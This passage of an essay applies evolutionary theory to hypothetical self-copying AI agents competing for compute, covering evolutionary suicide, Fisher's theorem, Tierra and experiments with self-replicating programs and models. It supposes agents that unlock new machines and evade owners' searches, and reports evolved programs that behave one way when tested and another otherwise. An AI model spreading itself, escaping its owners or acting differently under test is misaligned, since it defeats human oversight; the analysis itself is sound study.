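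Selection in the effort contest can raise or lower the number of agents. If 500 agents with effort 1 each need one unit of upkeep, a newcomer with the same effort that needs only half a unit gains half a unit of compute a week. It takes over, and the population rises to 667. This thrifty type must win 1.5 units of compute per unit of effort to break even. A type with effort 4 and one unit of upkeep needs only 1.25, so it can invade in turn, and the population drops to 200. In both takeovers, the type with the lower ratio of upkeep to effort wins.

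### Evolutionary suicide

In the contest as described, the population shrinks but never disappears. Ten agents remain when effort reaches 99, and they would die out only through bad luck. Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams published a model of this kind in 1994, in which larger animals have an advantage over smaller ones but the environment supports fewer large animals. If the advantage of size is large enough and its drawbacks are small enough, selection increases size forever. Matsuda and Abrams called this "runaway evolution to self-extinction", although Dieckmann and Ferrière class it only as deterioration, because numbers in the model never reach zero.

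In *evolutionary suicide*, which is more drastic, a new type invades a healthy population and, by spreading, creates conditions in which no type present can survive. According to Vitale and Kisdi's *Evolutionary suicide of prey* (2018), the earliest known example is in another 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams, about timid prey. Prey that forage less have fewer young but are also less likely to meet a predator. A predator spends time eating what it catches, so when prey are easy to catch, most predators are busy eating. As the prey become more timid, more predators are searching. This makes foraging more dangerous, which favors even more timid prey. Births fall until the population suddenly collapses.

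The model assumes that the number of predators stays the same, perhaps because they have other food. If they ate only this prey, their numbers would depend on it, and the collapse would not occur. It also would not occur if predators needed no time to eat, since scarce prey would then be in no more danger than abundant prey.

Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, built on an earlier finding that evolutionary suicide requires an abrupt transition to extinction. Suppose instead that a population's size fell smoothly to zero as its trait approached some limit. Near the limit there would be hardly any residents, so a newcomer would meet an almost empty environment. Types beyond the limit, by definition, cannot grow even in an empty environment, so they could not invade, and selection would push the population back from the limit. With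 an abrupt transition, plenty of residents remain right up to the limit, and a type that could not survive alone may do well among them. As Gyllenberg notes, the population then goes extinct from a relatively high density.

We can see this by adding a minimum viable number to the contest. Suppose that the agents jointly run a service that finds and unlocks new machines, and that it fails permanently if fewer than 150 agents contribute. Residents with effort 5.5 number about 154, so the service works. A newcomer with effort 6 gains 6/5.5 − 1, or about 0.09 units a week, so its type spreads. A population made up only of this type would number just 143, so the total falls as newcomers replace residents. It drops below 150 when there are about 50 newcomers and 100 residents. The service then fails and all the agents die out, including the more restrained residents, who are still the majority.

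The newcomer's growth rate does not predict the service's failure. It is positive until the service fails, but it was also positive in every earlier takeover, and the population survived all of those. Gyllenberg and Parvinen also found that an invader's fitness has to depend directly on the residents' trait as well as on the state of the environment. It does here, because a newcomer's share depends on both how hard the residents fight and how many there are.

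The rule about abrupt transitions has an exception. Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, study infections that spread at a rate set by the proportion of hosts infected, as sexually transmitted diseases roughly do. Hosts seek each other out even when few are left, so a new strain meets the same mixture of healthy and infected partners in a dwindling population as in a large one. The strain's environment never becomes "empty", and selection does not reverse as the hosts near extinction. The disease can therefore evolve until both it and its hosts decline smoothly to zero. Evolution toward milder strains can cause this as well as evolution toward deadlier ones, because hosts that live longer with an infection may infect more of the others and have fewer young.

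Selection can even kill a population by raising its growth rate. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give an example in which numbers change from one season to the next according to

N(next) = s × N² × e^(−N).

Here N is population density, and s is the evolving growth rate. Very crowded populations do badly, and so do very sparse ones, perhaps because mates are hard to find. A higher s involves no trade-off, so the type with the highest s always wins. But faster growth also makes the population overshoot further and then crash harder. The worst crash follows a season in which N is 2. If s is 15, N jumps to 8.1 and then falls to 0.29, which is above the 0.07 it needs to recover. If s is 20, N jumps to 10.8 and then falls to 0.047, just below the 0.053 it needs to recover, and the population dies out. Parvinen and Dieckmann put the highest s the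 population can survive at about 19.6.

In the boom-and-bust model described earlier, selection leads straight to chaos unless a reasonable trade-off steers it away. Managers watching such a population could not rely on a steady decline to warn them, but changes in the size or timing of its swings might.

A population that reaches an evolutionarily stable strategy can still die out. Bernhard, Grognard and colleagues (2010), in *ESS for life-history traits of cooperating consumers facing cheating mutants*, model consumers that divide each season between feeding and laying eggs. The schedule that produces the most eggs overall involves feeding less at times to spare the food supply, but a greedy mutant can invade it. There is another schedule that no mutant can invade, but consumers who follow it always die out over successive seasons, according to Bernhard and colleagues, who leave the proof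 to a later paper.

### Cheating bacteria

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by cooperating. Tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where a small minority become tough spores while the rest die or remain ordinary cells. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (Schaal, Manhes and Velicer, 2024) describes strains that cheat. A cheater makes few spores when alone, but proportionally more than cooperators do when mixed with them.

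Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003) tested what such strains do to a population over time, in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*. They mixed cheaters with a normal, cooperative strain and starved the mixtures so that they formed spores. The spores then germinated and multiplied on fresh food before the next round of starvation. Fiegna and Velicer repeated this cycle several times and counted both strains at the end of each starvation phase and each growth phase, so they could follow the cheaters' share and the size of the whole population separately. The outcome depended on the cheater:

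- Some cheaters persisted at a high frequency and had little effect on total numbers.
- Some persisted, but only after a severe disruption of the whole population.
- Some died out while the cooperators survived.
- In some mixtures, both strains died out.

The cheater's success within the group therefore poorly predicted what happened to the group, or even to the cheater. A strain that depends on cooperators to make its spores has difficulty making them once it has displaced most of the cooperators.

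Parvinen and Dieckmann cite the experiment as a case of evolutionary suicide, which seems right for the last stage. However, the experimenters supplied the cheaters, so the extinctions show that a successful invader can drive a population extinct, but not that the population would have produced that invader itself. The mixtures also had no neighboring populations to recolonize them. Schaal and colleagues later found that whether cheating occurs at all can depend on how much food each strain had before starvation began.

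Another Myxococcus experiment is closer to the effort contest, because all of its strains could form spores well alone. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) collected nine strains from distant places and starved them together in every possible pair. In most pairs, each strain harmed the other and total spore production fell, sometimes to zero. The winner depended mainly on how each strain responded to being mixed, not on how efficiently it made spores alone.

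### What can halt the decline

The simplest way for the race to stop is for extra effort to use more resources than it gains. In a 1999 paper, Kisdi notes that an arms race may stop because its drawbacks outgrow the advantage, or because a smaller population competes less. The second reason does not apply to the effort contest, since the survivors compete just as hard for the same flow. To illustrate the first, suppose that effort x uses x²/16 units instead of x. When residents have effort 4, a newcomer's net gain is −(y/4 − 1)², which is negative for every other effort, so the race stops there with 500 agents. The race stops in this way only if resource use rises steeply enough with effort, and early enough to keep the population above its minimum viable number.

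*Relatedness* can also restrain the agents. Divide the flow into many equal pools with the same number of agents in each, and let q be the average share of an agent's pool that belongs to its own type, counting itself. Extra effort now takes compute partly from the agent's own copies. A newcomer receives

(1 + x) × y / [qy + (1 − q)x],

and its best effort matches the residents' when x = (1 − q)/q. The population then settles at 1,000q agents.

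| Own type's share of the pool (q) | Stable effort | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 100 |

In the original contest, all agents share one pool and a new type makes up almost none of it, so q is near zero and effort keeps rising. A common ancestor is not enough to prevent this, because the outcome depends on whether an agent's rivals carry the same variant of the trait, and new variants keep arising. *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) estimates that a *Myxococcus* fruiting body should contain at least dozens of mutational variants even if it grew from a single cell, some of which may be cheaters.

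Spatial structure helps by keeping copies near each other. It can also limit how far a cheater spreads, because populations that live apart diverge and can become resistant to each other's cheaters. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance and limits effects of a defector mutation* (2022) reports such resistance among Myxococcus strains. The protection weakens as individuals move more. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model in which a highly mobile population needs a good deal of altruism to survive, but mobility lets slightly less altruistic types exploit the rest until the population collapses.

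Too little movement can also drive a species extinct. In another example, a species lives in scattered patches where local populations sometimes die out, and small ones cannot grow without immigrants. If traveling between patches is dangerous, selection favors staying at home, and eventually too few individuals travel to keep the species going.

Competition between groups favors restraint if groups often fail and others replace them. A pool of agents with effort 1 supports five times as many agents as an equal pool with effort 9. If each agent is equally likely to move, it also sends five times as many colonists to emptied pools. But a single migrant with effort 9 gains 8 units a week in a restrained pool and will probably take it over. Restraint can last only if pools empty and refill faster than such migrants convert them.

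That leaves *enforcement*. In an experiment reported by Infection Control Today, Myxococcus evolved a form of policing that removed the advantage of cheating. In the contest, when residents have effort 1, each extra unit of effort brings a net gain of 1 unit, so a penalty of more than 1 unit per extra unit would deter it. If enforcers catch only one offender in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10 units per extra unit. An agent with effort 2 receives only 4 units a week, so a fine on its weekly income would not be enough. The enforcers would have to shut it down or cut it off for some time.

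Enforcement also has to benefit the agents that do it. If policing takes a tenth of a unit a week from each agent and protects all agents equally, an agent that stops policing keeps that tenth and loses almost nothing. Its type spreads, policing lapses, and effort starts to rise again. Policing can last if the enforcers gain something that other agents do not, such as the compute they confiscate.

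## Theorems said to show that fitness is always maximized

Many ecologists assume that selection maximizes fitness. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes three textbooks that build on this assumption. The usual justification is a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930 and compared to the second law of thermodynamics. *The purpose of adaptation* presents it as the formal foundation for the view that organisms look as if their purpose were to maximize their fitness. If Fisher had proved that selection always raises fitness, the examples of selection going in circles or shrinking a population would have to be wrong.

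### Fisher's theorem with constant growth rates

Fisher claimed that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it cannot be negative, which seems to imply that fitness cannot fall.

Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives a short proof for types that copy themselves whole. Let pᵢ be the share of the population that belongs to type i, let fᵢ be that type's growth rate, and let f̄ be the average growth rate. A type gains share if it grows faster than average:

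dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

This is the *replicator equation*. If the growth rates never change, the average changes only because the shares do:

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ dpᵢ/dt = Σ pᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)² = Var(f).

(The third step subtracts f̄ Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), which is zero.)

In an empty compute pool, the fast type A grows at 0.6 per week and the careful type B at 0.4. If they start in equal numbers, the average growth rate is 0.5, each type is 0.1 away from it, and the variance is 0.01. So the average rises by about 0.01 in the first week, and it would approach 0.6 as A took over if the pool stayed empty.

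The proof also covers populations in which crowding subtracts the same amount from every type's growth rate. The differences between types are then unchanged, so the average *uncrowded* growth rate still rises at a rate equal to the variance. This is the case, described earlier, in which selection maximizes r.

In *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, Drossel lists the theorem's assumptions: no mutation, an infinitely large population, and a fitness that depends only on an individual's own genes. These assumptions generally fail, but Drossel thinks they are reasonable under strong selection in one direction, as when farmers breed cows for milk, where the farmers' standard doesn't change as the herd improves.

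### A prisoner's dilemma

The standard changes when agents affect each other. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose agents meet at random in pairs to trade. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. These payoffs are growth rates per year, and crowding subtracts the same amount from every agent's rate.

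If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator gets 3x on average and a defector gets 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors get 1 + x more than cooperators in every mixture, so they spread. The population's average payoff is 1 + 3x − x².

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
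| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Selection alone changes the population, and it lowers the average payoff from 3 to 1. A single score ranks the two types, since defectors win in every mixture, but that score is not the average payoff.

We can see where the proof breaks by letting the growth rates vary. The change in the average then has two parts:

df̄/dt = Var(f) + Σ pᵢ dfᵢ/dt.

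When half the agents are cooperators, the variance is about 0.56. The second part, the change in each type's own payoff, is about −1.31, so the average falls at 0.75 per year. When a defector replaces a cooperator, its higher payoff raises the average, but everyone then has one fewer cooperator to trade with, which lowers the average by more.

### What Fisher did prove

George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher's theorem covers only the first part of the change in mean fitness, and Warren Ewens later developed this reading. On their account, the theorem is exactly true. In Fisher's genetic version, each gene variant has an average effect on fitness, and the theorem gives the change in mean fitness that would follow if those effects stayed the same while gene frequencies changed. Birch points out that Fisher published an example of falling mean fitness in 1941, so Fisher can hardly have thought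 that mean fitness always rises.

Some biologists still hope to interpret the first part as the contribution of selection and the rest as the contribution of the environment. Price started with this view but came to doubt it, and Ewens rejects it. Birch agrees with Ewens, because selection often causes the changes that the first part leaves out. That seems right for the dilemma, where it would be odd to attribute the +0.56 to selection and the −1.31 to something else. Claiming only that selection raises fitness "in a constant environment" does not help either, because selection among these agents necessarily changes the mix of agents, which is their environment.

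The biologist Alan Grafen, by contrast, holds that the point of the theorem is to define fitness and prove that the effect of selection is always to improve it, according to *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*. Other forces may still make fitness fall overall, and the net change for a species is probably about zero on average. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* accounts for density dependence and a worsening environment in the same way.

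The accounting works for the compute pool. When B replaces A there, average growth starts near zero and ends at zero. The variance raises it during the takeover, the shrinking supply of free compute lowers it, and the two effects cancel over the whole takeover. They would cancel whichever type won, since every resident ends with a fitness of zero, so we can't identify the winner from the total.

Baez instead interprets the variance as the square of the speed at which the mix of types changes, with that squared speed defined as Σ (dpᵢ/dt)²/pᵢ. In the half-and-half dilemma, both shares are changing at 0.375 per year, so adding 0.375²/0.5 for each type again gives 0.56. Baez concludes that variance in fitness may not cause progress "but it does cause change". When fast copiers, raiders and defended agents replace each other in a circle, their shares keep changing in this sense.

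### Imperfect inheritance

Average fitness can fall even when no individual's fitness depends on the others. Patrick Moran showed this in 1964 with a model of a sexual population in which two genes jointly determine fitness. In that model, selection lowers mean fitness, and the population settles far from any fitness peak. Birch attributes this to the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. A gene that helps a parent may end up in a different combination in the offspring, where it does harm. Agents that copy themselves whole avoid this problem.

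Copying errors can also let a type spread even though it makes fewer copies. Suppose one type makes three copies per round, but small errors ruin half of them, leaving 1.5 that work. A sturdier type makes only two, but 90% of them work, leaving 1.8, so it spreads. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because a population on a broad, low plateau of fitness loses fewer offspring to errors than one on a narrow peak. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reports that experiments with viruses support this.

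Harris's own model replaces small random errors with deliberate redesign. Each AI designs its successors, and people decide how much compute each one gets. That amount is its fitness. Fitness need not rise in this model, because an AI might design a slightly less fit successor, which designs a still less fit one, and so on towards zero. Long-run success depends on how well an AI's whole line of descendants does.

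Harris then adds the assumptions that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself, a condition he calls η-locking. From these he proves that the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach. Self-copying agents would probably meet the locking condition easily, since exact copying is the simplest thing they can do. But the proof also requires each program's fitness to be a fixed number that doesn't depend on which other programs are running, and neither type in the prisoner's dilemma has such a number.

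### When the average does climb

*Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov, 2017) describes a well-known case in which average fitness never falls under frequency dependence. In this case, types meet in pairs and both parties to every meeting gain the same amount. The dilemma does not fit this case because a meeting can give one agent 5 and the other nothing.

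Even if the average payoff keeps rising, it may stop well below its maximum. Suppose agents can trade only with others that use the same data format, and each trade is worth 3, 2 or 1 to both sides depending on the format. If 80% of agents use the format worth 1 and 10% use each of the others, an agent's average payoff is 0.8 with the common format, 0.3 with the format worth 3 and 0.2 with the format worth 2. The common format takes over. The average across all agents rises from 0.69 to 1 and stays there, although it would be 3 if they all used the best format.

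Bratus and colleagues also consider three types in a ring, each of which grows only with help from the one before it. With help worth 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the population settles at shares of about 33%, 28% and 39%. Average fitness there is about 0.098, slightly below the 0.101 that a different mix would give, so it must fall if the population starts from that mix. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) shows that in a population that keeps cycling and never settles, average fitness can rise and fall within each cycle while its average over time stays constant.

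Doebeli and Ispolatov ask when a population whose traits evolve in small steps climbs a fixed hill, even if the hill isn't average fitness. At each point, selection favors the direction in which an invader's fitness rises most steeply. With a single trait, these slopes can always be added up to make a hill. In the agents' contest over a flow of compute, an invader with effort y gains y/x − 1 against residents with effort x. The slope at y = x is 1/x, so the height of the hill is ln x. The population climbs this hill forever while the number of agents keeps falling.

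When two or more traits evolve, there may be no fixed fitness landscape for selection to climb. One exists only if, for every pair of traits, the resident's value of the first affects selection on the second exactly as much as the resident's value of the second affects selection on the first. Doebeli and Ispolatov construct a model that breaks this condition. Near the point of highest carrying capacity, a higher resident value of trait 2 favors lower values of trait 1, while a higher resident value of trait 1 favors higher values of trait 2. The two traits cycle around this point indefinitely.

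Even where there is a quantity that selection increases, the population may split in two when it reaches the maximum, as the agents that specialized in different kinds of work did.

### Four meanings of "maximize"

People disagree partly because they mean different things by "fitness is maximized." Birch separates claims about the population's average fitness from claims about individuals, and claims about where evolution stops from claims about which way it moves.

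| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | A population is at a stable resting point if and only if its average fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably moves a population towards higher average fitness |
| Individual fitness | A population is at a stable resting point if and only if every individual has the fittest available type | Selection reliably moves a population towards that state |

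The dilemma is a counterexample to both claims about average fitness. But it fits the claim that individuals are as fit as possible at a resting point, because a cooperator in a population of defectors would do worse. Game theorists call such a resting point a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that nobody can gain by switching alone.

The individual claim can fail under sexual inheritance. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist it, while people with two copies have sickle-cell anemia. The gene persists at a steady frequency even though many people lack the fittest combination. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares this population to a streetcar at a temporary stop. A later mutation might give resistance without anemia, and the streetcar would move on until it reached a final stop at a Nash equilibrium. Birch accepts this argument only if the right kind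 of mutations occur and the environment stays the same for long enough. An AI agent that copies itself whole passes on its best combinations intact, so this obstacle would matter less.

The claim that selection moves populations towards the fittest types fails whenever three types replace each other in a circle.

### Grafen's links between selection and optimization

In his *Formal Darwinism* project, Grafen tries to justify treating organisms as if they were maximizing fitness. He borrows from economics the idea of an optimization program, which consists of a set of available options and a quantity to maximize. Here the quantity is an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the population average. He proves links between this program and changes in gene frequency. The most important is that every individual has the best available option if and only if no heritable difference,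 actual or imagined, would be expected to spread and no available option would be favored if introduced.

The original proofs assume that no mutation occurs, that everyone faces the same problem, and that fitness does not depend on what others do. Grafen later extended them to social behavior by using *inclusive fitness*, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives. Frequency dependence was harder to include, and Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested treating the current mix of types as part of the environment, much as invasion-fitness theory does. The best type today can then become a poor one when the mix changes.

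Birch accepts the proofs but disputes what follows from them. If everyone in a population has exactly one sickle-cell gene, everyone has the best option and nobody is fitter than anyone else, so Grafen's conditions hold. Yet in the next generation, a quarter of the children will have two copies and a quarter will have none, so the conditions don't guarantee that the population will stay as it is. The links also hold at every stage of a rock-paper-scissors cycle, so they cannot show that evolution moves towards the best option.

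Birch later gave a more charitable reading in *Fitness maximization*, that Grafen has identified a kind of equilibrium in which individuals maximize fitness. Whether evolution tends to reach such an equilibrium is still an open question. Birch doubts that theory alone can settle it, because the answer depends on how genes interact, which mutations occur and how long the environment stays the same. He proposes looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, and studying organisms that seem close to a maximum to infer the conditions that must have produced them.

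In 2014 Grafen still wrote of "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that a fully general proof faces serious technical difficulties, but defend inclusive fitness as an approximation that social biology could hardly do without. The remaining, narrower disagreement is about how often the approximation is good enough, which only studies of particular organisms can settle.

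### Why optimization models often fit

It is still true in general that an ESS, a type that no available alternative can invade, is the best type in the environment it creates. Gyllenberg and colleagues pointed out that this is why optimization models often fit organisms in the environments where biologists find them. A biologist who studied the population of defectors would measure a payoff of 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, and would correctly predict defection, even though the population's average payoff would be only a third of what it could be.

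The same method can fail as soon as someone intervenes. Suppose an observer finds type B in the compute pool, with 20% of the compute free, and calculates how fast each of the four types would grow under those conditions. B has the highest growth rate, zero, and the other three would shrink. Then the machines' owners increase their searches, which adds 0.1 per week to every type's rate of loss. With 20% free, B would now shrink at 0.10 per week, D at 0.13, C at 0.14 and A at 0.30. The observer would conclude that B is still the best type and that all the agents will soon be gone.

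Both predictions fail because the observer treated the free share of compute as fixed. As B agents disappear, they free up compute, and their numbers settle at 60,000. That leaves 40% of the pool free, which lets C grow at 0.02 per week. C replaces B and settles at 62,500 agents, with 37.5% of the compute free.

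## Experiments with self-copying programs

In the worked examples so far, we chose the types in advance and decided how they would affect one another. In an experiment with self-copying programs, a researcher instead sets the rules of a small artificial world, starts it with one program or with random code, and sees which types arise and whether a single score could have ranked them.

### Tierra and its parasites

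The best-known early system is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Tierra is a simulated computer whose programs cannot run anywhere else. Ray developed most of it on a laptop that ran about 12 million Tierra instructions an hour.

Memory and processor time are scarce in Tierra. The memory holds about 60,000 instructions, and the programs in it take turns on the processor. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It begins with the oldest, though programs that make many errors reach the front of the reaper's queue sooner. Variation comes mainly from copying errors, at a rate of about one changed bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

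Ray wrote a single ancestor program, 80 instructions long, that only copies itself. It finds its own beginning and end, reserves a block of memory of the same length, copies itself into that block one instruction at a time, and sets the copy running. The first copy takes 839 steps.

Random changes to ordinary machine code nearly always break it, so Ray designed a language that tolerates them better, with only 32 instructions. A program in this language finds a piece of code by searching for the nearest matching pattern, which may be in a neighboring program. Programs cannot overwrite each other, but they can run each other's code.

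This rule made parasites possible. If one particular bit of the ancestor changes, the pattern that marks its copying routine becomes the pattern that marks the end of the program. The mutant then measures its own length as 45 instructions and produces offspring that lack the copying routine. These offspring cannot copy themselves alone, but near an ancestor they run its routine instead. They finish copying sooner than the ancestor because they are shorter, and they harm it only by competing with it.

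In one run of about a billion instructions, several more types followed:

| Type | Length | How it makes copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own code |
| Parasite | 45 | With a nearby host's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own code, while the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Second parasite | 51 | With the resistant host's copying routine |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own code and with parasites' processor time |
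| Social type | 61 | With its own code, but only next to a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | By taking over the processor as social neighbors pass control between them |

The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite uses its copying routine, the routine replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, the parasite's processor time goes into copying the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. This left a population of close relatives, and the social type spread among them. It was shorter because it relied on its neighbors for part of the work, which also made it vulnerable to the cheaters.

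No single score fits these results, because the growth of the 45-instruction parasite was frequency-dependent. The parasite can spread among ancestors, so it would need a higher score than theirs. But when hosts become scarce, most parasites die because they have no copying routine within reach, and the hosts recover. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in repeated cycles. Among resistant hosts, the same parasite soon disappeared.

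### What made short programs win

Tierra also produced very short programs that copied themselves without help. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports one with 22 instructions that needed 146 steps per copy, making it 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor. In other runs, the programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, however long the runs continued.

This is roughly what the theory predicts. The reaper pays little attention to a program's type, so crowding adds a similar death rate to all of them, which is the case in which selection maximizes growth rate. (The match is not exact, because the reaper takes the oldest programs first.)

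Ray also tested non-parasitic programs against each other with mutation switched off. A program of length 79 coexisted with one of length 80 or 81, but drove one of length 93 extinct after about 6 million instructions. It drove one of length 89 extinct in under a million instructions, because that program needed about 40% more steps per copy than normal. The number of steps per copy is therefore a better score than length, which is only a rough guide to it.

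Parasites weakened even this ranking. When Ray started a population with hosts of twenty different lengths, only the eight shortest remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same mixture, sixteen types remained, including the parasite. Ray seems to have done only one run of each kind, but the result fits the theory that more types can coexist when the environment has more than one component.

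The advantage of being short also depended on how Ray set the number of steps each program got per turn. If every program gets the same number, short programs finish more copies. But Ray could also give longer programs longer turns. If turns were proportional to length, the 22-instruction program would copy itself only about 1.6 times as fast as the ancestor, because its turns would be much shorter.

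In runs with proportional turns, programs stayed at lengths in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to lengths of about 400 to 800 within one or two million more. When the rule favored long programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. Programs with the same language and ancestor could thus become shorter or longer depending on how the system divided processor time.

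Longer programs could also endanger the whole population. Two communities died out soon after the typical length of their programs rose from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the programs grew, so each copy contained more errors, and probably few could still produce working offspring.

At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, where the ancestor copied one. This cut the work from ten steps per instruction to five. The program then used a sixth step for a trick that doubled its share of processor time. That trick resembles effort in the contest over a flow of compute, since it can help a program only while others don't use it. If every program used it, each would have its original share and still be taking the extra step.

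### Programs that copy themselves and solve problems

Tierra started with a program that could already copy itself, whereas Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in machine code for the Z80, an old processor. When two programs interact, the system joins them into one 64-byte program, runs it for up to 512 steps, and puts the two halves back in their places. A program multiplies only if running the joined code happens to write that program over its partner.

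Programs compete for a limited number of places on a grid, and each program has only 32 bytes for its copying code and everything else. In every round, each program also has a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced at random.

The researchers divided the grid into 32 regions and gave each region a formula to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n. Calculating its region's formula correctly raises a program's chance of interacting from 30% to as much as 100%, but the program still has to copy itself.

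The first successful copiers moved two bytes at a time and needed all 32 bytes to do it. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because they overwrote programs that could solve tasks but could not copy themselves as well. Later, programs that used a single block-copy instruction took over. They needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose again.

Compact copiers had two advantages. A random change is less likely to damage a copying routine of a few bytes than one that fills the whole program, and when there were tasks, compact copiers could use their spare bytes to earn more interactions. When the researchers removed the tasks, leaving only the first advantage, compact copiers still took over, but more slowly, even though every program now interacted at the full rate. When the researchers disabled the block-copy instruction and the instructions most similar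 to it, a more complicated compact copier replaced the early type, but it did so consistently only when there were tasks. Without tasks, the takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

Compact copying code evolved here too, but every program stayed 32 bytes long, so the cause was not that shorter programs finished sooner. Copying became more reliable, and the number of tasks solved rose. A single score might rank the programs within one region, but it could not easily rank them across the whole grid, because code that gets extra interactions in one region may get none in another.

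Carrying copying code also had a cost. In a version where the system did the copying, programs solved more of the harder tasks.

In another experiment, the more steps a program took to solve its task, the lower the researchers set its chance of interacting. Programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they stopped early when tested on the task but kept running when they interacted with a partner, which gave them time to copy themselves. A single conditional instruction distinguished the two situations by checking a number that was nearly always above zero in the test and always zero in an interaction.

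### Fewer copies but better ones

Hintze ran a similar experiment with tiny language models. Each parent passes a string of code to its offspring. Running the code trains a new model, which then writes out the code again, sometimes with errors. Each model is limited to 40 trillion operations. It uses some of them for its own training and the rest to produce offspring, each of which takes a trillion operations.

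| Model | Operations spent on training (trillions) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| First successful mutant | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| Second successful mutant | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutant was slower to train and had fewer offspring than the ancestor, but it spread because far more of its offspring worked. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%.

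In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents by how little training they used, without counting working offspring. A mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation. Because Hintze's rule caused the extinction, the result doesn't show what would happen under free competition, but it does show that copying speed can be a very poor measure of success.

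Hintze also tried models that copied their weights directly, with random changes, and reproduced by doing well at a simple block-catching task. Average performance stalled at 57 to 60%. In twelve of the hundred populations with the highest mutation rate, evolution stopped because a mutation turned off the line of code that produced further mutations. Exact copiers had no defective offspring, so they took over long before any population mastered the task.

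### A grid with and without a lifespan

Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026), in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, studied a grid of cells that all update at the same time. Each living cell contains its own neural network with 44 weights, which calculates the cell's next state from its neighborhood. A network spreads when a nearby cell copies it. In the long runs, each weight in the copy had a 2% chance of changing. Only space was scarce, since every cell got the same processor time.

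Some runs had what the researchers call a life budget, which limits a cell's age, not its use of compute. In one run with a limit of four steps, cells kept dying and new networks kept filling the gaps. In an otherwise identical setup without the limit, cells filled the grid and few then died, so few new networks could form. The number of distinct networks rose at first, then fell as the grid settled into stable colonies.

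A limited lifespan did not always sustain the population. In four of the 24 long-run setups, the population died out early. All four combined a lifespan limit of four steps with a 50% chance, at each step, that a cell would replace its network with a mutated copy of a neighbor's. Populations with only one of these conditions survived.

Jain and colleagues describe these changes as drift rather than adaptation. A network has to keep its cell alive, but they found no other goal that selection was pushing it towards. They measured diversity and did not test whether some networks spread better than others, so the experiment provides little evidence about ranking. But it shows that copying with inherited variation can continue for 1,000 steps without any obvious improvement.

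### Rising strength and cycles in Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and edit warriors. In each round, a search algorithm looked for a warrior that did well against the winners of earlier rounds, and the new winner joined the list of opponents.

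Some warriors copy themselves around the memory during a battle, but this does not get them into the next round. The search algorithm selects which code to keep. The experiment therefore tests how competition affects strategies, not what happens when programs control their own reproduction.

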